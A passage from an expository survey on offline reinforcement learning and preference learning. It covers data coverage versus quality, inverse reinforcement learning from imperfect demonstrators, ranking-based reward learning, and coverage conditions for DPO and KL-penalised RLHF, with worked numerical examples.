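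SACo is still a good predictor in some settings. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies games among very large numbers of agents, found a strong correlation between state-action coverage and performance. Trajectory quality was a weaker predictor, except with expert or fully random data.

### Exploration without a task

Data can also come from a program that explores without any task at all. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this with a method called ExORL:

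1. An exploration program acts in the environment for a million steps without any reward. It might seek out states that it predicts badly, for example, or states far from those it has already visited.
2. The experimenters choose a task and add the matching reward to every recorded step.
3. An offline algorithm learns the task from the result.

The same recordings can serve many tasks, because only the rewards change. Yarats and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk, run and flip, using either exploratory data or recordings of an agent learning to stand. The exploratory data improved performance by 106% on average.

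Much of that advantage comes from tasks that had no narrower data of their own. The standing agent's recordings worked well for standing but not for the other tasks. A collector who knows the task in advance should therefore not expect exploration to double performance.

Adding a little exploratory data was often enough to make an ordinary algorithm, TD3, perform well. Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data with narrow data collected for one task, keeping the total at a million steps. On other tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, a relatively small share of exploratory data let TD3 match TD3+BC trained on the narrow data alone. TD3+BC is a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded behaviour. TD3 has no safeguard against overestimating unrecorded actions, but it has less need of one when the data include the results of many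 bad actions. On purely exploratory data, TD3 generally beat the specialized offline algorithms.

Seeking more novelty did not always help. With a simulated robot arm, random movement produced better data than any of the exploration programs, because the programs drove the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. With a running half-cheetah, exploration rarely reached the fast gaits that earn high rewards, and the learned policies still performed well below the optimal one.

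### When random data win

On standard benchmarks, mostly robotics and Atari games, noisy expert data usually work best and random data worst. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) found the reverse in factory scheduling, where the task is to assign operations to machines so that all the jobs finish as early as possible. The paper compared schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (a search method that gradually improves a population of schedules) and random choices.

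The table shows the percentage by which the learned policies' schedules took longer than the best known schedules, so lower is better. CDQAC is van Remmerden and colleagues' own pessimistic algorithm.

| Training data | Quality | Coverage (SACo) | Cloning | IQL | CDQAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 0.58 | 1.0 | 29.1% | 19.9% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.89 | 3.0 | 13.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
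| Rules and genetic algorithm | 0.81 | 4.0 | 22.4% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Random | 0.58 | 7.7 | 21.9% | 21.3% | 10.7% |

Cloning did best with the highest-quality data, while CDQAC did best with random data. Across these and some further datasets, CDQAC's shortfall had a rank correlation of −0.95 with coverage and no significant correlation with quality. IQL did worst on the random data. Van Remmerden and colleagues suggest that coverage matters most for algorithms like CDQAC, whose updates use estimated values of actions that may not be in the data.

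CDQAC's results varied by up to two percentage points between runs, so its ranking of the four sources is less certain than it appears in the table. When each policy could draw 100 schedules and keep the best, random data and the combined data tied at 5.9%. The random data held 100 schedules per problem and the dispatching rules only 16, so part of the difference in coverage comes from the amount of data. But size cannot explain the whole difference, because the genetic algorithm supplied 200 schedules per problem and still covered less than half as many distinct pairs as the random data.

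Scheduling has two features that make bad data unusually useful. Every step has an exact reward, based on the delay it adds to the finishing time. Every schedule also has the same number of steps, so a random scheduler reaches the late stages of a problem as often as a good one. Van Remmerden and colleagues removed these features one at a time by cutting recordings short at random, replacing every negative reward with −1, or giving the whole reward at the end. Before these changes, random data was slightly better than the other sources on the small problems they used. After each change it was the worst, tying with the dispatching rules when the whole reward came at the end.

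Many robot tasks lack both features. The reward often arrives only on success, and an unskilled operator's recording may end early when they drop an object. Recording length can also change how much good data a dataset contains. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) describes a dataset in which only a small fraction of episodes had high returns, but those episodes were so much longer than the rest that they made up about 30% of all steps. Offline reinforcement learning tended to outperform imitation learning where poor data were abundant.

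*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports the view that learners given rewards can cope with bad actions. It uses artificial environments with a known optimal policy and blends that policy with a noise policy in varying proportions. IQL assembled good behaviour from fragments of very noisy data.

Results on the older locomotion benchmarks suggest that performance depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. *Expert or not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) proposes a quality score that can be computed from the data and an estimate of that behaviour's value, without training an agent. The score correlated strongly with the combined performance of several offline algorithms. But recordings end when a hopper or walker falls, so better recordings on those tasks also tend to cover more of the states a good policy needs, and a correlation cannot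 fully separate quality from coverage.

### Random exploration and recoverable deviations

If the most useful coverage lies near the optimal policy's path, a collector should do better by aiming for states near that path than by exploring at random. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a method called RECON. The learner has expert demonstrations but no rewards. It uses a limited number of steps in the environment to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next, and then practises mostly inside that model.

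Their starting point was CMIL, an earlier method with a single pessimistic policy that avoids situations the world model predicts poorly. Because the same policy collects the data, the world model gets few chances to improve in those situations. RECON adds a second policy, the explorer, which only collects data. The two policies maximize different rewards:

$$r_{\text{main}}=D-10\,U,\qquad r_{\text{explorer}}=D+10\,U\,G$$

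D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's. U is the disagreement among ten predictors in the world model and is high in unfamiliar situations. G, between 0 and 1, estimates *recoverability*. To compute it, RECON runs the main policy for five steps from the end of the explorer's imagined path and checks whether the policy returns to expert-like behaviour. With U = 0.1, the main policy loses 1 point. The explorer gains 0.9 points if G is 0.9, but only 0.1 if G is 0.1.

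In an episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150, in short bursts, and the main policy for the rest. Only the main policy is in control at test time. CMIL uses the same objective for its policy, so differences between the methods come from the data they collect. These are some of the results for simulated tasks, averaged over three training runs, with and without a delay between choosing an action and carrying it out:

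| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze (success) | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Closing a faucet (success) | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Pressing a handle (success) | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Walker, running (return) | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Hopper, standing (return) | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |

The gains were uneven, and three runs per task are too few to draw conclusions from small differences. In the point maze, the reason for the improvement is fairly clear. CMIL's policy tended to drift into a wall at one turn, and its data contained little about how to recover. RECON collected more data close to the expert's path and less data far from it. The prediction error of RECON's world model on expert recordings was 38% lower than CMIL's. On the data each method collected itself, RECON's error was 25% higher than CMIL's because its data included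 more unusual movements.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the explorer's objective with simpler ones. Random collection improved the world model's general coverage but devoted too little time to deviations relevant to the task. Seeking uncertainty while ignoring recoverability could match RECON early in training but did worse later, most clearly in the point maze and with the running walker. It was even less efficient than plain imitation at reducing uncertainty about the situations the main policy encounters. The same number of environment steps therefore helped more when the learner used them to explore mistakes it could undo.

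RECON counts a state as recoverable only if the current policy can return from it, so the explorer has little incentive to visit states where recovery is possible but not yet learned. If a robot has never righted a tipped cup, someone may still have to demonstrate how.

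## Inferring the reward when no demonstrator is optimal

People who demonstrate a household chore seldom supply rewards. To outperform them, a learner must first infer the reward through inverse reinforcement learning. Even optimal demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions.

### What one optimal demonstrator leaves open

Suppose an operator always grips cups by the handle. If the operator acts optimally, gripping the handle earns at least as much reward as gripping the rim or the base. But the demonstrations don't show whether gripping the rim is nearly as good or far worse, and the learner will need that information to choose a grip for a cup without a handle.

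The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe each of these functions as the sum of two parts. One part moves value between successive states without changing which policy is best, and the other is a penalty on actions the demonstrator never takes. The penalty can be anything from zero to the largest value the range of rewards allows, which is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99.

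Poiani and colleagues reduce this range by adding imperfect teachers whose distance from the optimum the learner knows. If a second operator always grips by the rim and loses at most ξ by doing so, then

$$0\;\le\;r(\text{handle})-r(\text{rim})\;\le\;\xi$$

With ξ = 0.1, gripping the rim can be at most slightly worse. The second operator is informative because they act differently from the first and do nearly as well. An operator who copied the first would add no information, and neither would one who might be arbitrarily bad. To use the extra information, the learner must also estimate the imperfect teachers' policies, which takes more data if those teachers rarely take some actions.

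### Intersecting the teachers' constraints

Poiani and colleagues still need one optimal teacher. Kim and colleagues do without. They consider rewards that are never negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, because otherwise doubling the reward would double every suboptimality. For a policy with occupancy measure d, they define

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{d'}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d'(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

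where d′ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. This is the ordinary suboptimality multiplied by 1 − γ. Each teacher k has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared bound ε_k on their suboptimality. The feasible set is then

$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,r:\ \mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d_k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every teacher } k\,\}$$

Each teacher excludes the rewards under which they would be doing worse than declared, and the learner keeps whatever survives all the exclusions. A standard linear-programming solver can search this set, because r belongs to it exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, that satisfy two kinds of linear constraint:

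$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for all } k$$

The first makes v at least as high as the value of the best policy, and the second keeps each teacher's value within ε_k of v.

Adding a teacher can shrink the set of feasible rewards but cannot enlarge it. Suppose the earlier teachers together visited 100 state-action pairs. A reward of 0.01 on each of those pairs and 0 elsewhere is feasible because it makes all of those teachers optimal. Under that reward, a new teacher who spends 30% of the time on other pairs would fall 0.003 short of optimal, so any declared bound below 0.003 for the new teacher rules the reward out. A bound of 0.003 is less strict than it looks, because the rewards add up to 1 across the 100 pairs and each is therefore only 0.01.

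The more common approach, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. It then finds the single reward that best explains all the data, so a majority of bad teachers can lead it to the wrong reward. For example, if one teacher chooses the right grip 99% of the time, two always choose the wrong one, and the method assumes all three are equally noisy, it will infer a reward that favors the wrong grip. In Kim and colleagues' method, if the two bad teachers have a declared bound of 1, they rule out no rewards, and the good teacher's constraint still holds.

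### Two guarantees

Let d\* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy. Both of Kim and colleagues' guarantees limit the *mismatch*, the most that this policy can fall short under any feasible reward:

$$G=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d^{*})$$

The first depends on closeness to optimal behaviour. Mix the teachers in any proportions λ_k that add up to 1. Then

$$G\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\Big|\sum_k\lambda_k d_k(s,a)-d^{*}(s,a)\Big|+\sum_k\lambda_k\varepsilon_k$$

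If the best mixture of teachers differs from optimal behaviour by 0.1 in total and its average bound is 0.05, the mismatch is at most 0.15. Mixing is of limited help because different teachers' mistakes don't cancel. The bound is small only if at least one teacher rarely does anything the optimal policy would not.

The second guarantee needs no such teacher. Consider any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. For each one, there must be a teacher k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

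$$\sum_{s,a}(\tilde r-r')(d^{*}-d_k)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon_k-\delta\;\le\;\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d_k)\;\le\;\varepsilon_k$$

The second condition means that under r′ the teacher has almost used up the declared allowance. The first means that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over that teacher. The teacher's suboptimality under r̃ is the sum of three terms:

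$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d_k)=\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^{*})+\sum_{s,a}(\tilde r-r')(d^{*}-d_k)+\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d_k)$$

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least ε_k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε_k, so the teacher's bound excludes r̃. If the same argument excludes every such r̃, the mismatch is at most δ.

### Visiting every state is not enough

Kim and colleagues call the second condition coverage, but it requires more than data that include many states. Suppose mugs and glasses arrive equally often, and each has one right grip and one wrong grip. The true reward is 1/2 for a right grip and 0 for a wrong one. One operator always grips mugs correctly and glasses incorrectly, and a second operator does the reverse. Together, their data include every state-action pair. Each operator's expected reward is 1/4 and the optimal policy's is 1/2, so each operator's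 true suboptimality is 1/4. Suppose both declare exactly that value.

If the reward is reversed so that only wrong grips earn it, each operator again scores 1/4 out of a possible 1/2. The reversed reward is therefore feasible, and the mismatch is 1/2, the largest possible value here. Adding a third operator who is right 80% of the time with both kinds, with a declared bound of 0.1, would exclude the reversed reward, because that operator loses 0.1 under the true reward but 0.4 under the reversed one.

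A small mismatch doesn't ensure good behaviour either. A reward can be almost the same everywhere but slightly favour the wrong actions. No demonstrator loses much under such a reward, so it is feasible whenever every bound is above zero. The policy that is optimal under the true reward doesn't lose much either, so the mismatch stays small. Yet a learner trained on this reward would choose the wrong actions.

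To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximizes the gap between the teachers' average score and the score of a policy known to be much worse, such as a random one. This fails in the mugs and glasses example, where the average of the two operators' policies is exactly a random policy. Another remedy is to add constraints that one teacher outperforms another by at least a given margin, if someone knows such a margin. These constraints exclude a completely flat reward.

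### When a declared bound is false

The guarantees also require the declared bounds to be true. Suppose an operator makes a single choice between gripping the handle, which has a true reward of 1, and gripping the rim, which has a true reward of 0. If g is the handle's reward minus the rim's, the true g is 1. A careful operator grips the handle 80% of the time and a careless one 20%, so their true suboptimalities are 0.2 and 0.8.

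| Bound for careful operator | Bound for careless operator | Feasible values of g | Share of range favouring the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 0.8 (true) | −0.25 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.2 (true) | 0.1 (understated) | −0.25 to 0.125 | 33% |
| 0.8 (overstated) | 0.8 (true) | −1 to 1 | 50% |

Understating the careless operator's bound excludes the true reward, and most of the remaining rewards favour the rim. Someone who usually grips the rim can be nearly optimal only if the rim is nearly as good as the handle, or better. The learner can't detect the error, because a flat reward satisfies every bound, even a false one, so the constraints never contradict each other. Overstated bounds are safer because they never exclude the true reward, but those in the last row exclude no rewards.

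Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually while monitoring validation performance. This requires another way to measure performance, which is often missing when the reward has to be inferred.

### Tests with portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each leading from one square to another. A teacher who doesn't know about a portal acts as if it weren't there. The researchers recorded 100 runs by each teacher and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the optimal policy's suboptimality under the learned reward, so lower is better.

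| Teachers | Method | With 1 teacher | With 20 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first arrangement, the twentieth teacher is optimal. In the second, all the teachers are equally skilled, so the improvement comes from wider coverage. This improvement is the best evidence that imperfect teachers with complementary knowledge can together reveal a reward that none of them could reveal alone.

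The test is still easy. All the teachers head for the same corner, so they have far more in common than the operators with the mugs and glasses. Every teacher, including the optimal one, had a declared bound of 0.1, so the experiment did not test the case where each teacher's skill must be estimated. The measure also has the same weakness as the mismatch, since a flat reward would score a perfect zero. The results do not include how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true one.

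A second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each question required a chain of one to five calls to arithmetic tools, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five teachers knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, then measured how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one teacher to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

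These teachers were even more artificial. Real people who don't know the right tool tend to pick a plausible wrong one instead of marking every mistake with the same word. The much worse policy used for comparison had "unknown" in every call, so the learner in effect received examples of pure error. The wrong answers in the evaluation did contain real tool names, which makes the result somewhat more meaningful, but nobody used the scores to train a model that answers questions.

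### Ranking attempts

People who can't measure how suboptimal a demonstrator is may still be able to tell which of two attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network gives each state a reward, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the total rewards for two attempts into a probability that one ranks higher. Training on short excerpts from the attempts yields thousands of comparisons from a dozen demonstrations. If the learned reward rises from terrible attempts to mediocre ones, it may keep rising for attempts better than any in the data, in which case reinforcement learning can find them.

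With 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When paid online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

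*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which learns a reward without human rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the clone, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three runs. The paper also proves a condition under which a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator, and a poor demonstrator makes this condition easier to meet. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of up to 0.01 in the reward for each state, the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator's return is more than 2 below the optimum, even if the learner optimizes the reward perfectly.

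D-REX assumes that adding more noise makes behaviour steadily worse, which *Imitating the Imperfect* notes may not hold in more complex tasks. Noise also disrupts both good and bad habits. If the demonstrator always grips cups by the rim, rim grips will be most common in the least noisy attempts, and the learner may infer that they are desirable.

After learning a reward, T-REX and D-REX must train a policy in the environment or a simulator. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, avoid this by learning a policy without a reward. Their method assumes that all the demonstrations are attempts at one simple policy. It considers replacing each recorded action with a nearby one and looks for the most consistent policy that these changes permit. The designer sets how much an action may change, allowing larger changes for inexperienced teachers. This can remove slips caused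 by an unsteady hand, but it may keep a mistake that the teacher makes every time, because that mistake already looks consistent.

### Modelling how people go wrong

Another way to avoid declared bounds is to estimate each teacher's faults from the data. IRLEED, by Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, only needs to know who gave which demonstration. It assumes that teacher i pursues the true reward r plus a personal bias b_i, and chooses actions with precision β_i:

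$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+b_i}(s,a)\big)$$

A high β_i means demonstrator i nearly always takes the action they believe is best. The method fits r jointly with every demonstrator's bias and precision. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that ordinary maximum-entropy learning, which ignores these differences between demonstrators, only matches the average demonstrator.

In a simulated moon-landing task with noisy and biased teachers, IRLEED earned 1.28 times the best teacher's return, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the teacher model. IRLEED also benefited from data that were nearly useless alone. In Space Invaders, it scored 768 when trained on a simulated expert and 123 when trained on recordings of human players, whose screenshots did not match the simulator's colours and timing. When trained on both, it scored 910. The algorithm without the teacher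 model gained nothing from the human recordings.

IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward, because the data depend only on the sum of the shared reward r and each teacher's bias b_i. A shared reward of zero fits the same behaviour if each bias contains that teacher's entire reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases, which moves whatever the teachers have in common into r, including any mistake they all share.

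In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and gave the learner the correct model of each. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

Optimal behaviour is often the same under many rewards. A rational operator always grips the handle, whether it is slightly better than the rim or far better. A noisy operator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula grips the handle 52% of the time if the difference in reward is 0.1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. We can therefore infer the size of the difference from how often the operator makes mistakes.

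Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. The learner gained about as much information from this behaviour as it would have from ruling out two of the four rewards.

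The benefit depends on how the learner models the person's irrationality. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated a systematically irrational person as rational but noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes only noise will infer that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them. But in many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still did much better than one that assumed noise.

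## Coverage in a fixed set of comparisons

A robot's actions influence which states it meets next. A language model that answers a single question has no such influence, because users choose the prompts. The concentrability ratio for a prompt x and a response y therefore splits into two factors:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)}=\frac{\rho(x)}{\mu(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ(x) is how often users send the prompt, and μ is the data distribution. The first factor measures *prompt coverage* and is the same for every policy, while the second measures *response coverage*. Suppose medical questions make up 20% of use but only 1% of the comparisons, and the best answer to each question makes up 2% of the responses raters see. For a policy that always gives the best answer, the ratio is 20 for the prompts and 50 for the responses, which multiply to 1,000. In a longer conversation,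 the model's earlier replies affect what the user writes next, so prompt coverage depends on the policy again.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) derive a similar split for data in which people compare two actions in the same state. They point out that the data collector can control which actions people compare but not which states occur. A developer can likewise sample as many responses as it wants, but has to collect or guess the prompts. It still cannot sample every possible response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

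### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine only differences in reward. These differences are enough to choose between responses to the same prompt, but only if a chain of comparisons connects the responses. Suppose raters compare a with b, and c with d, but never a or b with c or d. All four responses are in the data, but more comparisons of the same pairs would not show whether a is better than c.

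*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the coverage condition for a single prompt. Every response must be linked to every other through a chain of pairs that raters have compared. A rater who ranks four responses supplies six pairs and links all four at once.

For rewards that are linear in features φ(x,y), the data have to cover differences between feature vectors. The matrix to examine is the average of

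$$\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}$$

over the compared pairs. If the two responses in each pair are always equally long, the data reveal nothing about the value of length, even if they include responses of every length.

Large differences are also hard to measure. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150, and at a gap of 10, about one in 22,000. In 50 comparisons, the better response would usually win every time at either gap. For this reason, the guarantees in this field contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

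### A response nobody compared

Take one prompt and three responses, a, b and c. Raters compare only a and b, and prefer a 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. For this pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(a)/π(b). With β = 1 and a reference model that gives a and b equal probability, the loss is lowest when a is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as b. The probability of c can be anything:

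| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.693 |
| Sensible policy | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 0.582 |
| Policy that nearly always answers c | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | 0.582 |

The last two policies both reach the minimum, and c may be nonsense. More comparisons of a and b would not separate them.

Training begins at the reference model, so it need not end at the worst of these solutions. But researchers have repeatedly observed DPO lowering the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which must raise the probability of others. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be desirable. Suppose the policy depends on a single feature, politeness, which is 0 for b, 1 for a and 2 for c, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. After training on the same comparisons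 with β = 1, the policy gives b 9%, a 24% and c 67%. Both compared responses become less likely because the policy extrapolates from them to a more polite one. This is an improvement if users like c best, but a mistake if they find it obsequious. A policy with a separate parameter for each response has no such basis for extrapolation, so DPO may raise the probability of a bad response.

### Accurate on the data, wrong for the policy

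Training a separate reward model does not always avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that when rewards are linear, ordinary training gives a squared error in reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, that shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. But the policy that maximizes the estimated reward can still be bad. In a problem with four responses, they prove that this policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

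Even one rarely compared response can lead the policy to choose badly. Suppose raters compare a and b thousands of times but compare c only once, with a. If c's true reward is 1 lower than a's, c still has a 27% chance of winning. If c wins, the best fit gives it the highest reward the model allows, and the policy will choose c. The average error over the compared pairs stays tiny because only one of them contains c.

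Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative:

1. Fit the reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep every reward function that lies close enough to the fitted one, where closeness means agreement on the compared pairs.
3. Value each policy by the lowest score that any of these functions gives it, relative to a reference point.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value.

The reference point is necessary because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In the example, some of the remaining reward functions place c far below a, so the learner chooses a. The loss now shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, and the guarantee requires the data to cover only the optimal policy.

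They connect the failure of the ordinary method with Gao and colleagues' (2022) finding that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward model. This pattern, *reward over-optimization*, differs from ordinary overfitting because a reward model can be accurate on new comparisons of the same kind and still be wrong about the trained policy's responses.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 responses in the data and overrates the remaining one by 1. Its average error on the data is 0.001. A policy that always gives the overrated response has a concentrability coefficient of 1,000, and the average error on its own responses is 1. Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error guarantees a good policy for a given data distribution, but that for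 any fixed error above zero, there are distributions under which the resulting policy can be very bad.

### Comparing whole attempts

Raters often compare complete attempts, such as two videos of a robot, and do not judge the individual steps. Zhan and colleagues extend the pessimistic method to this case and to reward models that need not be linear. Their guarantee depends on how well the data cover whole trajectories:

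$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

where τ is a complete attempt. This can be far larger than the coefficient for single steps. In the ten-choice task with recoverable mistakes, the random demonstrator has a C\* of 4. But only one of its recordings in 1,024 contains ten correct choices in a row, so its trajectory coefficient is 1,024.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that covering single steps is not enough in general. In a simplified version of their example, there are two moves, each left or right, and the recordings contain only left-right and right-left, equally often.

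- In world 1, each left move is worth 1 and each right move 0, so left-left is best.
- In world 2, the values are the other way round, so right-right is best.

Every recorded attempt scores 1 in both worlds, so the raters' choices are random and give no information about which world the learner is in. Any learner therefore loses an average of 1 out of a possible 2 across the two worlds. The single-step coverage coefficient is still only 2, because each move appears in half the data at each step.

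*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this result as showing that trajectory coverage is essential. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that under somewhat stronger assumptions it is not. They use an inequality that originated in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). If g(s,a) is the error of the learned reward at one step, H the number of steps and C_sa the step-wise coefficient, then

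$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^{2}\;\le\;H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h}g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^{2}\Big]$$

The left-hand side of the inequality is the error for the policy of interest. The right-hand side contains the error in the *total* reward of the recorded attempts, which comparisons can reduce. For the random demonstrator in the ten-choice task, the inequality multiplies the squared error by at most 40, whereas trajectory coverage alone gives a factor of 1,024.

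Three assumptions account for the difference. The total reward must be a sum of rewards for single steps. The class of value functions must satisfy completeness for every candidate reward. Both attempts in each pair must come from the same policy, whose actions depend only on the current state. The left-right example violates the third assumption because the second move is always the opposite of the first. A policy that ignored its first move and went left half the time on each move would produce left-left in a quarter of its recordings, and comparing those with right-right would answer the question. If the state included the first move, a policy could produce the original recordings, but the state-action pair "went left, go left again" would be missing and the step-wise coefficient would be infinite.

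The additive reward also matters. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does, such as a proof that one wrong step ruins. Even when each attempt is labeled a success or failure, a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts for a task with H steps, or about a million for 20 steps.

Their result helps most when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot arm can reach a cup by several routes. When a language model writes token by token, the state is all the text so far. The last state-action pair then contains the entire response, so covering that pair is the same as covering the whole trajectory.

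### What the KL penalty adds

Song and colleagues show that DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty need different coverage, although they have the same objective and many researchers regarded them as equivalent. *Global coverage* means that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some constant for every policy under consideration. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In this analysis, the compared responses come from the reference model.

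Without global coverage, DPO can fail even if the reward implied by its policy is almost exactly right on the data. Suppose the reference model never gives response c, and the implied rewards of a and b are each too low by a small amount s. Their probabilities are then both too low by a factor of e^(−s/β), and the remaining probability may go to c:

$$\pi(c)=1-e^{-s/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 leaves about 10% of the probability for c, and an error of 0.5 leaves over 99%. Because the reference model never produces c, the KL divergence is infinite in both cases, and the policy's value under the shared objective is minus infinity.

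Reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the penalty on responses sampled from the policy in training. If the policy starts to answer c, the samples contain c, and the penalty rises without anyone having to label it. The argument for a bound takes two steps. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The reference model then scores at least −R and pays no penalty, while the trained policy scores at most R minus its penalty. Since training maximizes the difference between score and penalty,

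$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The trained policy must therefore stay within this neighbourhood of the reference model, so the comparisons need to cover only that neighbourhood. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee would fail if the reward model's scores had no limit, but developers routinely clip or normalize them.

The neighbourhood can be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference model gives about once in 500 million attempts. Local coverage requires less than global coverage, but it can still be unrealistic when the penalty is weak.

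#### Adding fresh samples to DPO

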